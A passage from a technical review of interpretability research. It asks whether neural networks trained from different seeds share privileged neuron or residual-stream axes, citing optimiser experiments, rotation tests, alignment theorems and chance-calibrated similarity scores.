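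Direct comparisons of optimisers support the suspicion about Adam. In a model with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared optimisers on a larger model, a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. They used a single gain for all coordinates and replaced softmax, which forces each token's attention weights to add up to 1, with a modified rule that allows a token to attend to nothing.

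| Optimiser | Kurtosis of the stream | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam's √vᵢ without the running average mᵢ) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained eight times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained eight times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| Adam with its averages computed along rotated axes | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the table. The rotated version of Adam removed the outliers with almost no drop in performance, and it differs from standard Adam only in the axes along which it computes its averages, whereas SGD differs in many ways and needed far more training.

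But Adam can't be the only cause. When Kaul and colleagues kept the rotated optimiser and restored the ordinary attention rule, kurtosis was 323.0. With separate gains for each coordinate it was 380.9, and with LayerNorm it was 188.4. In a longer training run with the ordinary attention rule, the remaining outliers were mostly at the first token of the text, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 for other tokens.

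He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, likewise found that normalisation contributes. When they trained with Adam, outliers appeared under every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned gains. Removing the normalisation layers greatly reduced the outliers, provided other changes kept training stable. Outliers probably appear where they do mainly because Adam depends on the axes, while normalisation and attention influence how large they become.

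### Recurring axes

A coordinate can have unusual values without meaning anything. One that always equals 20 is an extreme outlier but carries no information about the text. Kaul and colleagues suspect that real outliers are like this, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. Two models could also have coordinates that respond to the same inputs without either model having outliers. Matching coordinates would be justified only if the same patterns of response to inputs recur along coordinates in different models, which can't be inferred from whether the models have outliers.

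de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for recurrence in 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The largest had 3 billion parameters. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed.

De Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the stream over each sentence's tokens, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation because these had enormous values in most models. Using 60% of the sentences, they paired each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of the other that correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. Several coordinates could have the same partner, as in the search for universal neurons. The score is the average correlation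 of these pairs on a separate 20% of the sentences. They computed it in both directions and averaged it over four depths.

The baseline was the same search after a random rotation of one model's stream, averaged over ten rotations. The average score was 0.27 along the models' own axes and 0.25 along random ones. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models that differed only in their seed had a higher score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as for other pairs. Whatever makes the axes recur is therefore not specific to models with the same architecture.

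The effect is consistent but very small. Squaring the two scores gives a rough estimate of the variance that matched coordinates share, about 7% along the models' own axes and 6% along random ones. Most of the 0.27 would remain even if the axes were arbitrary. The score along random axes is also well above the 0.1 expected for 1,280 uncorrelated coordinates, which suggests that much of the variance in real streams lies along relatively few directions.

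An average advantage of 0.02 could mean that nearly every coordinate matches slightly better than chance, or that 4% of coordinates have an advantage of 0.5, the threshold for a universal neuron, and the rest have none. The averages that de Varda and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases. It is also unclear whether they equalized the coordinates' variances before the rotation or only afterwards. If only afterwards, a few outlier coordinates could dominate every rotated axis and make the random baseline too low.

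They ran the same test against two other kinds of targets. Rotation lowered the average correlation with brain activity in people reading the sentences from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It also lowered the correlation with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, by an average of 0.018 to 0.054.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the highest score and tested it on separate data. This rotation scored higher than the models' own axes for every model and every target. For matches between models, the gap was much larger than the advantage of the models' own axes over random ones. The gap was smaller for brain activity. When the test included all language-responsive locations in the brain, random axes scored 0.037, the models' own axes 0.044 and the best rotation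 0.057, so the models' own axes were about a third of the way from random to best. De Varda and colleagues call the models' own axes "partially canonical".

A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did almost as well as a separate rotation for each. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks involve only 23 target properties and a stream with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room to give each its own axis.

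The advantage of the models' own axes develops during training. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 checkpoints, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average advantage rose from 0.003, indistinguishable from zero, at the start to 0.014 at the end, and most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. In the two largest sizes, the matching score peaked within about the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. Over the same period, a similarity score that ignores rotation kept rising. Someone relying on matched coordinates would have concluded that the models were growing apart while the geometry of their streams was becoming more alike.

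Sweeney found a similar gap between one-to-one matching and rotation in Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs and differ in more than their seed. He fitted several maps from one model's residual stream to the other's and measured the share of variance each explained on new text. The best reordering with sign flips scored −0.72, worse than always predicting the average. A rotation scored 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. The two streams share information that no one-to-one matching of coordinates captures.

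A few coordinates did match. Sweeney kept only those that had the same partner and the same sign on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and computer code, which left between 0.5% and 3.1% of coordinates in three pairs of models. For the smaller Qwen models, he pushed each of the 28 matched coordinates far from its normal value and did the same to its partner in the other model. The resulting changes in the models' output scores had a weak average correlation of about 0.18, but for the ten pairs with opposite signs the correlation was clearly higher than with a random coordinate (0.19 against 0.02). A small minority of coordinates may therefore account for most of the advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured, though Sweeney's models and methods were different.

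### An experiment on the cause

de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may also cause tuning to recur. Adam scales each weight separately, including the weights through which MLP neurons write to the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same inputs as they do, and if those neurons recur in other models, so will the coordinate. But they did not vary the optimiser, and the studies that did vary it measured outliers, not recurrence.

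An experiment combining the two would settle the matter. One would train several seeds of a small transformer in four versions, with either Adam or SGD and with either a single gain or a separate gain for each coordinate, until all had the same prediction error. One would then compare seeds within each version, recording every coordinate's advantage over random axes and not just the average. With SGD and a single gain, the advantage must be zero by symmetry, apart from chance, so this version would check the measurement. An advantage with Adam and a single gain would show that Adam is enough to make tuning recur, and an advantage with SGD and separate gains would show that separate gains are enough. One could then check whether each of the coordinates with the largest advantage receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, and whether those neurons also match between seeds.

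SGD may be too slow for this with larger models. Muon, a newer optimiser, might work instead because it rescales whole directions of a weight matrix rather than single weights, so its steps rotate along with the matrix. But *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers who use Muon usually train the embeddings with Adam. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam could still favour the stream's axes unless a different optimiser trained the embeddings too.

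## Whether single neurons inside a nonlinear layer mean anything

Rotating a transformer's residual stream doesn't affect its MLP neurons, because the matrices that read from the stream can be adjusted to cancel the rotation. But the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before σ gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, and later layers can't always undo the change. A network therefore depends on its particular neurons, but networks trained from different seeds may depend on different ones.

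### Why rotation fails

Suppose two neurons have pre-activations a = (1, −1), σ is ReLU, and R is a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns (a₁, a₂) into (a₁ − a₂, a₁ + a₂)/√2. Rotating first gives Ra = (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which R then rotates to (0.71, 0.71), so σ(Ra) is not equal to Rσ(a).

A later layer cannot always undo the effect of rotating the pre-activations before ReLU. Without the rotation, ReLU turns the pre-activations (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). With the rotation, the same two inputs have pre-activations (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so a later layer that receives only this output cannot tell the two inputs apart.

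Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, because σ(Pa) = Pσ(a) for any reordering P. With ReLU, we can also double a neuron's input weights and offset and halve its output weights without changing the function, because ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a) for c > 0. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, doesn't quite allow this, because GELU(2) is 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Neither reordering nor rescaling makes matching neurons harder to find.

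Even if a network depends on its axes, networks trained from different seeds may depend on different ones. Similarly, traffic works only if all drivers keep to the same side of the road, but which side that is varies by country.

### Rotating a trained layer

Most experiments on this question use convolutional networks, which process images. In these networks, the counterpart of an MLP neuron is a channel, a filter that a layer applies at every position in the image. The nonlinearity acts on each channel separately. Khosla and Williams apply a random rotation to the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of the original filters detect edges, but the rotated filters show little sign of edge detection. Linear CKA computed before the nonlinearity can't detect this change.

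Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network could learn to work with rotated channels. In a network without nonlinearities, the next layer can always undo a rotation, as the matrices that read from the residual stream can. To find out whether retraining could achieve something similar in a nonlinear network, they took a small network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 92% accuracy. The procedure was:

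1. Multiply the pre-activations of the first layer by a random rotation.
2. Freeze that layer and retrain all the later ones on the same images.
3. Rotate the second layer, freeze the first two, and retrain the rest.
4. Continue in this way through the network.

Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error grew as the rotations extended to deeper layers. For comparison, Brown and colleagues froze the same number of early layers at random weights and trained only the rest. The error rose by a similar amount, so rotating trained layers did about as much damage as never training them. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so in deeper layers. The first few layers were less sensitive, but this may be because the network depends little on them. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which random features replaced the early layers of an image network without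 much loss.

This is strong evidence that the axes matter to how the network works. But a random rotation is a drastic change because it mixes all the channels of a layer at once. The test doesn't show how many other sets of axes, chosen more carefully, would have worked just as well.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides evidence that the nonlinearity itself makes activations line up with certain axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons' own axes. In one network, a middle layer of 24 neurons had 48 such directions. Bird then swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees from one of these directions to another and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the activation function's directions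 rather than the neurons' axes. Untrained networks had no such clusters.

Bird trained using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, so the clusters can't come from the optimiser effect that probably produces outlier coordinates in the residual stream. But the clusters formed around only some of the available directions. The experiment also didn't compare seeds, so it can't show whether two networks use the same axis for the same property of the image.

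### Comparing neurons across seeds

To compare seeds, Brown and colleagues paired the channels of two networks one to one and measured

max over reorderings p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Y_p(i))

where Xᵢ and Y_p(i) are the activities of paired channels. They treat a score near 1 as a sign that the two networks have the same channels in a different order. In the limit of infinite width this should happen, because the random starting weights of two networks then no longer differ in any way that matters. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at increasing widths, up to 32 times the standard one, and averaged the score over all layers. It stayed almost flat. If widening a network does lead to a unique set of neurons, the width required is far beyond 32 times the standard one.

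Wide networks tolerate noise better than narrow ones, which can explain much of the apparent evidence that they converge, without any closer match between neurons. That evidence came from earlier experiments in which researchers reordered one network's neurons to match another's and then averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks on CIFAR-10, this increased the error by less than 2%. However, Brown and colleagues found that averaging also becomes less harmful with width when the neurons are not reordered. Even averaging a trained network with a random one does less damage at greater widths.

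They also found that two untrained networks match each other better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths, and they take this as evidence against a shared basis. This would be weak evidence on its own, because the axes of untrained networks are random, so a high score between them can't be due to training finding the same neurons twice.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found the opposite in four networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Untrained networks scored lower than trained ones on every measure, including one-to-one matching. The two studies used different architectures, images and ways of reading a channel's activity, so it is unclear whether training generally makes neurons more alike.

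Comparing a network with a rotated copy of itself is a better way to test for shared axes, because rotation changes only the axes. Gurnee and colleagues used a random basis this way when they counted universal neurons. Khosla and Williams rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers of a random rotation Q. These are given by Q^α = exp(α log Q), where α = 0 leaves the axes alone and α = 1 applies the full rotation. For each α, they rotated one network's activations and recalculated the soft-matching score with the other network. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, rotating one set should not change the score on average.

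The score fell steadily as α increased. This happened when comparing ResNet20 networks with different seeds, in both early and late layers, when comparing ResNet20 with a different architecture (VGG16), and when comparing networks trained on different sets of images. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks arrive at "similar (though obviously not identical)" bases.

Kapoor and colleagues report a similar test with a single random rotation. They compared pairs of networks with different seeds, layer by layer, using the correlation after one-to-one matching. The table gives the lowest and highest layer scores for each network.

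| Network | Own axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The advantage of the networks' own axes varied greatly between layers, ranging in ResNet50 from 3% to 181% of what appears to be the rotated score. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers, where networks tend to detect simple features such as edges and corners.

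### How both findings can hold

The measured matching scores are higher than after a random rotation, which suggests that the axes aren't arbitrary, but lower than the score near 1 we would expect if every seed found the same axes. Brown and colleagues' evidence against a unique basis therefore doesn't conflict with Khosla and Williams's evidence against an arbitrary one.

For example, suppose 30% of the neurons in one network have a partner in the other with a correlation of 0.95, and the other 70% have a correlation of 0.3, the same as every neuron has after we randomly rotate one network. The average correlation is about 0.5 before the rotation and 0.3 after it, even though most neurons have no real counterpart. The average before rotation could also be 0.5 if every neuron matched moderately well.

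An early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), found that some features recurred reliably in several networks while others did not. Groups of units also covered the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, even though the individual units differed. This pattern could arise if networks pack the same features into their neurons differently. Longon and colleagues chose soft matching for their work on superposition because it is sensitive to such differences.

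In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to brains. They report that axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, such as keeping fewer neurons active at once. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports agreement above chance but doesn't show how close the agreement is.

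If some axes work better than others, networks trained from different seeds might share axes because training favours the better ones. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The training objective rewarded some networks for matching the axes of a reference network and others for differing from them. At every layer, the networks trained to match were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the soft-matching score used to measure the match also falls if a network represents different information. The networks trained to differ may therefore have been less accurate because they avoided useful information, rather than because their axes were worse.

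### Sharing the early layers

Some of the differences between seeds seem to start in the first layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network A, copied its early blocks into a network B, froze them, and trained the rest of B from a new random start. Sharing only two blocks made B's later neurons match A's significantly better. This held for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

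The networks also became easier to combine. When Brown and colleagues fed the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers, without any map in between, the error was lower than for networks that shared no blocks.

They suspected that the residual stream was responsible, since it carries the axes of the early layers through the network. To test this, they made the stream of a ResNet-20 completely linear, as in a transformer. The results were much the same as in the ordinary ResNet-20, so a linear stream is apparently not the cause.

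Whatever the mechanism, the result suggests that later layers partly adapt to arbitrary choices made in earlier layers. If so, two networks could have few matching neurons in their later layers even if either set would work equally well. The experiment doesn't establish this, because sharing trained blocks also gives both networks exactly the same early features.

### When neurons have to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions two networks must have the same neurons. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, turns one network's pre-activations into the other's without losing information. They call them strongly aligned if each neuron's pre-activation in one network is a multiple of a single neuron's pre-activation in the other. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two successive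 layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for all neurons that the task uses.

For ReLU, the reasoning is as follows:

1. A neuron's output has a kink where its pre-activation crosses zero, because it is flat on one side and rises on the other.
2. The next layer's pre-activations inherit this kink if the neuron has a nonzero output weight and the data fall on both sides of zero. Yamins and Nayebi call such a neuron "used".
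3. An affine map can't create, move or remove a kink. If the next layers of two networks are weakly aligned, their kinks must therefore occur at the same inputs.
4. Each used neuron in one network then crosses zero exactly where a neuron in the other does. Since the pre-activations of the two networks are also related by an affine map, one neuron's pre-activation must be a multiple of the other's.

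In the 45-degree example, the original neurons have kinks where a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0, while the rotated neurons have kinks where a₁ = a₂ and a₁ = −a₂. The two layers therefore can't be weakly aligned after the nonlinearity if the network uses all four neurons. The theorem also covers softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, using curvature instead of the kink.

At least m/d of the neurons must match, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the fewest neurons that any network of that architecture could use to do the task equally well. If a task needs at least 1,000 of 4,000 neurons, at least a quarter must match. When the alignment is approximate, the guaranteed share shrinks with the square of the error. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the constants in this formula, so it doesn't yet predict a match rate for any real network.

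A second theorem requires weak alignment only at the final layer, and it implies that the neurons match at every earlier layer as well. It needs the stronger assumption that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant neurons. It also allows exceptions for a set of weights so small that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in it. Trained weights are not randomly chosen, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training leads to the exceptions and whether real networks are close to minimal. They argue that many neurons are probably needed, since larger language models continue to make better predictions, but they don't measure this.

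The low count of universal neurons in GPT-2 is consistent with the theory, but suggests that these models are far from meeting its conditions. Superposition is one possible reason. In the example with four features in two units, the best linear map from one network to the other explained only half the variance, so the layers were not weakly aligned and the first theorem doesn't apply. The second theorem would rule out such differences between minimal networks with exactly the same outputs. But models trained from different seeds have only similar outputs, and small differences can grow when traced back through the layers.

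Experiments by Thobani and colleagues on AlexNet-like networks also suggest that many neurons don't match. Linear maps between networks trained from different seeds worked well before each nonlinearity and much less well after it. If most channels were positive multiples of channels in the other network, ReLU would have preserved the agreement. Yamins and Nayebi, who discuss these experiments, interpret the drop as a sign that the networks make real use of their nonlinearities, and note that the networks become more similar again after the next linear step.

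In the theory, agreement comes from the difficulty of the task, but Kapoor and colleagues have evidence for another cause. In their image networks, nearly all the eventual alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that the architecture and the statistics of the images are largely responsible. Their evidence weakens the case that the theorems explain the agreement researchers observe, though it doesn't affect the proofs.

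### A test for language models

Most of this evidence comes from image networks, and the match rates may not carry over to language models. Edge detectors are useful for almost any photograph, but it is unclear how much of a language model consists of equally standard components. Yamins and Nayebi extend their theorems to transformers with ReLU or softplus, and find that MLP neurons have privileged axes but the residual stream does not. They expect GELU to behave similarly. This is a mathematical result about idealised models rather than a measurement of trained ones.

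The GPT-2 counts already make it implausible that every seed finds the same neurons. They leave open whether the unmatched neurons are interchangeable ways of doing the same work. To find out, one could take two GPT-2 models, A and B, and replace the neurons in one of A's MLP layers. One would freeze the replacements and everything before them, then retrain the layer's output matrix and all later layers. There would be four versions:

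- A's own neurons, as a control
- A's neurons after a random rotation of their pre-activations
- untrained neurons with random weights
- B's neurons, reading from A's residual stream through a linear map fitted to turn A's stream into B's

If B's neurons worked as well as A's own while the rotated ones did much worse, the axes would matter, but another seed's axes would serve A equally well. The low count of matching neurons would then reflect a choice between equally good sets. If B's neurons did as badly as the rotated ones, and the map between the streams was accurate on new text, A would need something that B's neurons don't compute. If even the rotated neurons worked as well as A's own, neuron axes would matter little in language models, and counting matches would reveal little about what the models share. Since a language model may compensate for one damaged layer, one would also have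 to repeat the test on several layers in succession, as Brown and colleagues did with their image network.

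## How much agreement a looser comparison produces by chance

Networks usually look more alike when researchers compare groups of neurons or whole subspaces instead of single neurons. They may share features that each network spreads over many neurons, but the score would rise somewhat even if they shared nothing. A looser comparison allows every match that a stricter one allows, so its best fit to a given sample is at least as good. Some of the increase comes from fitting chance patterns in the sample, because a looser comparison has more numbers to adjust. For two layers of 768 neurons, a rotation has 294,528 adjustable numbers and a linear map has 589,824.

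### Chance agreement between unrelated neurons

Suppose we use the 768 neurons of one layer to predict a neuron in an unrelated network, over 1,000 inputs. After we subtract its mean, the target neuron's activity is a vector in a 999-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of the predictors fill a 768-dimensional subspace. On average, 768/999 of a random vector's squared length lies in such a subspace, so the linear fit explains about 77% of the variance by chance. It explains none of the variance on new inputs. If the activities are Gaussian, its mean squared error there is about 4.3 times the target's variance, much worse than always predicting the average. With 100,000 inputs, the fit would explain only 0.8% of the variance by chance.

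Searching for the best single match gives much less room for chance. Over N independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons typically has a size of about 1/√N, and the highest of K such correlations is about

√(2 ln K / N)

For the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium, this is 0.15 with 1,000 inputs and less than 0.001 with 100 million. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, but even if 100 million tokens were equivalent to only 100,000 independent ones, it would be 0.015.

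The formula underestimates the highest chance correlation for units that are rarely active. If 100,000 latents are each active on ten random tokens out of a million, always with the same strength, the formula gives a highest chance correlation of 0.005. But a given latent will share one of its ten tokens with about ten others, and its correlation with each of those is 0.1.

### Agreement that more data does not remove

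Sampling noise therefore can't explain the matches between GPT-2 neurons. Correlations that come from influences shared by many neurons are a bigger concern, because they don't shrink as the sample grows. Neurons that do different things may all be somewhat more active on common words, or near the start of a text. If position in the text accounts for 9% of the variance in each of two neurons' activity, and both respond to it in the same way, they will have a correlation of 0.09 even if the rest of their activity is unrelated. That is nearly 200 times the highest correlation we would expect from sampling noise over 100 million tokens.

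Searching for the best match makes this worse. If position accounts for 30% of one neuron's variance and another network has a neuron that responds only to position, the two neurons have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55. This agreement is real because both networks represent position, but the other 70% of the first neuron's variance may have no counterpart in the other network.

The random baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtract partly corrects for this problem. Random mixtures of a model's neurons can still vary with position and word frequency, so agreement from these sources raises the baseline too. Shuffling the tokens to make a baseline would not help, because it destroys every relation between the networks, including their shared response to position.

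### Groups of neurons in image networks

Two older studies of image classifiers compared groups of neurons as well as single ones. For *Convergent Learning* (2015), researchers trained four networks on ImageNet from different seeds, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They correlated the channels of two networks over the whole validation set to find each channel's best match. In the first of the five convolutional layers, 17% of channels had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, and was 75% in the fifth.

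They then tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second was enough for a fairly good prediction. This suggests that small groups of channels correspond even where individual ones don't. In one example, four channels in one network and three in another all responded to green objects, so any one-to-one pairing would leave one of the four without a proper partner.

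In the three deeper layers, even an unrestricted weighted sum predicted poorly. Its error in the fourth layer was 0.478, barely better than the 0.488 under the heaviest penalty. The researchers could not tell whether the networks really differed or the fitting had gone wrong. There is some sign that the fitting went wrong, because a moderate penalty gave a lower error (0.423) than no penalty. The unrestricted sum could have used the same weights, so its best fit to the same data could not have been worse. The study also reports no comparison with untrained networks or shuffled images.

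Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, made subspaces the basis of the comparison. They trained five networks from different seeds for each of several designs, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each neuron v they recorded its activities over many inputs as a vector z_v. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every neuron x in X satisfies

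dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖

and every neuron in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. Here span(Y) is the set of all weighted sums of Y's activity vectors, and ε is the tolerated error. With ε = 0.5, weighted sums of the other group must account for at least 75% of each vector's squared length.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one. To find it, Wang and colleagues started with all the neurons in both layers and removed any that the other network's remaining neurons could not reconstruct. They repeated this until no more neurons needed to be removed. Their similarity score is the share of neurons left.

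The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deeper networks. Overfitting can't explain the low scores, because it makes unrelated neurons easier to reconstruct, which would raise the score. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher, but Wang and colleagues attributed this to the data and labels the networks shared. Even in those layers, they found few small groups that matched. Two untrained networks also showed some similarity, which the researchers attributed to all the starting weights being drawn from the same distribution.

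Comparing subspaces therefore did not reveal convergence that neuron matching might have missed. This counts against the idea that networks trained from different seeds generally differ only by a linear change of axes, but it is weaker evidence against shared features in superposition. In the earlier example with four features in two units, the best linear map explained half of each unit's variance, an error of 0.71. At any tolerance below 0.71, the largest match would be empty, although both networks store the same four features. Wang and colleagues ask whether subspace matching is the right measure.

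### Calibrating scores against chance

Linear CKA involves no fitting, but it too has a chance level that depends on the size of the layers. For two unrelated layers, each with d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the score over n inputs is about

d / (n + d)

With 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.43. For layers of 4,096 neurons, as in GPT2-medium, it is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs but 0.004 with a million.

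In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined how much this matters for the hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's capability. But more capable models tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers had reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

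To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They computed the similarity score s for the real pairing of inputs, such as images with their captions.
2. They shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each image had an unrelated caption, and computed the score again. They repeated this at least 200 times.
3. They took the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
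4. They reported max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0), which is zero for a score at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect score.

If the reported score was a maximum over layers, all layers were shuffled in the same way and the maximum was taken again after each shuffle. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes an adjusted score of 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Besides CKA, they measured neighbour overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. For unrelated models compared on n inputs, the overlap is k/(n − 1) on average, or about 1% for ten neighbours here, regardless of layer width. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

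| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA with an existing correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit by rotation (on a subset of the models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the link between similarity and capability, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are. Raw scores can be very misleading. For example, a version of CKA that is sensitive only to very small distances was near 1.0 before calibration and about zero afterwards.

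Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a score of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, while another has a score of 0.42 and a chance level of 0.4. Calibration takes the highest score from the first pair but the threshold from the second, which gives 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would get 0.44. In the original LLaMA models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, which would mean that larger models agree less. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend with model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

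Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. Koepke and colleagues found that it drops sharply on larger sets of inputs if k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test becoming stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

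None of this work compares language models that differ only in their random seed. Those models should be much more alike than a vision model and a language model, and calibration lowers high scores less. With a chance level of 0.43, calibration would lower a CKA of 0.95 only to 0.91. Neither CKA nor neighbour overlap depends on the choice of axes, so even a high calibrated score would not show whether individual neurons match.

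### Controls for a fair comparison

Any comparison that involves choosing a pairing or fitting a linear map should use one set of inputs for that step and another to compute the score. De Varda and colleagues did this when they matched coordinates between models. On the roughly 376 sentences they used for pairing, the strongest of 768 chance correlations, positive or negative, would be about 0.2, not far below their average score of 0.27. On the separate scoring sentences, chance pairs would average zero. With text, the two sets should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens have a lot in common. Held-out data doesn't remove agreement due to position or word frequency, which recurs in every document, and it doesn't lower the chance level of linear CKA.

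For those problems, researchers need a random counterpart, and the right choice depends on the claim:

| Counterpart | What a higher score for the real networks suggests |
|---|---|
| The same networks with shuffled inputs | The networks' responses are related in some way |
| Tokens shuffled only among others with the same position and a similar frequency | The relation goes beyond position and frequency |
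| One network's activations after a random rotation | The agreement depends on the networks' own axes |
| Untrained networks with the same architecture and inputs | Training increased the agreement |

The second row applies Gröger and colleagues' general point that shuffling has to preserve any grouping among the inputs. An untrained counterpart matters because even random networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so they can agree without having learned anything, as Brown and colleagues' untrained image networks did.

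The layers or dictionaries also need equal dimensionality, or a correction for the difference. By the formula for best matches, going from 4,096 neurons to a dictionary of 131,072 SAE latents raises the highest chance correlation by only 19%. But in a linear fit over a million independent tokens, 4,096 unrelated predictors explain 0.4% of the variance by chance, and 131,072 explain 13%. Subspaces need the same correction, because a larger one contains more of any vector by chance.

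## Whether agreement rises once superposition is undone

If superposition causes a count of matching neurons to miss shared features, separating the features in each network before matching should raise the score. In the four-feature example, it raises the score to 1. Network A stores a₁ = f₁ − f₂ and a₂ = f₃ − f₄, network B stores b₁ = f₁ − f₃ and b₂ = f₂ − f₄, and the best match between their units has a correlation of 0.5. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the latents ReLU(a₁), ReLU(−a₁), ReLU(a₂) and ReLU(−a₂) equal f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄. The same operation on b₁ and b₂ gives the same four features in a different order, so each latent in one network has a correlation of 1 with a latent in the other.

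Separating the features also corrects the ranking of the networks by similarity to A. Network C, which stores f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₅, shares only three features with A, but it scores higher than B when units are matched to A's (0.75 against 0.5). When latents are matched instead, B scores 1 and C scores about 0.75, because three of the four latents have a partner.

We could choose the right latents here because we knew the features. For a trained language model, researchers have to rely on SAEs, which can miss features or compute something that the network doesn't represent. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the networks shared hidden features.

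### Two one-layer language models

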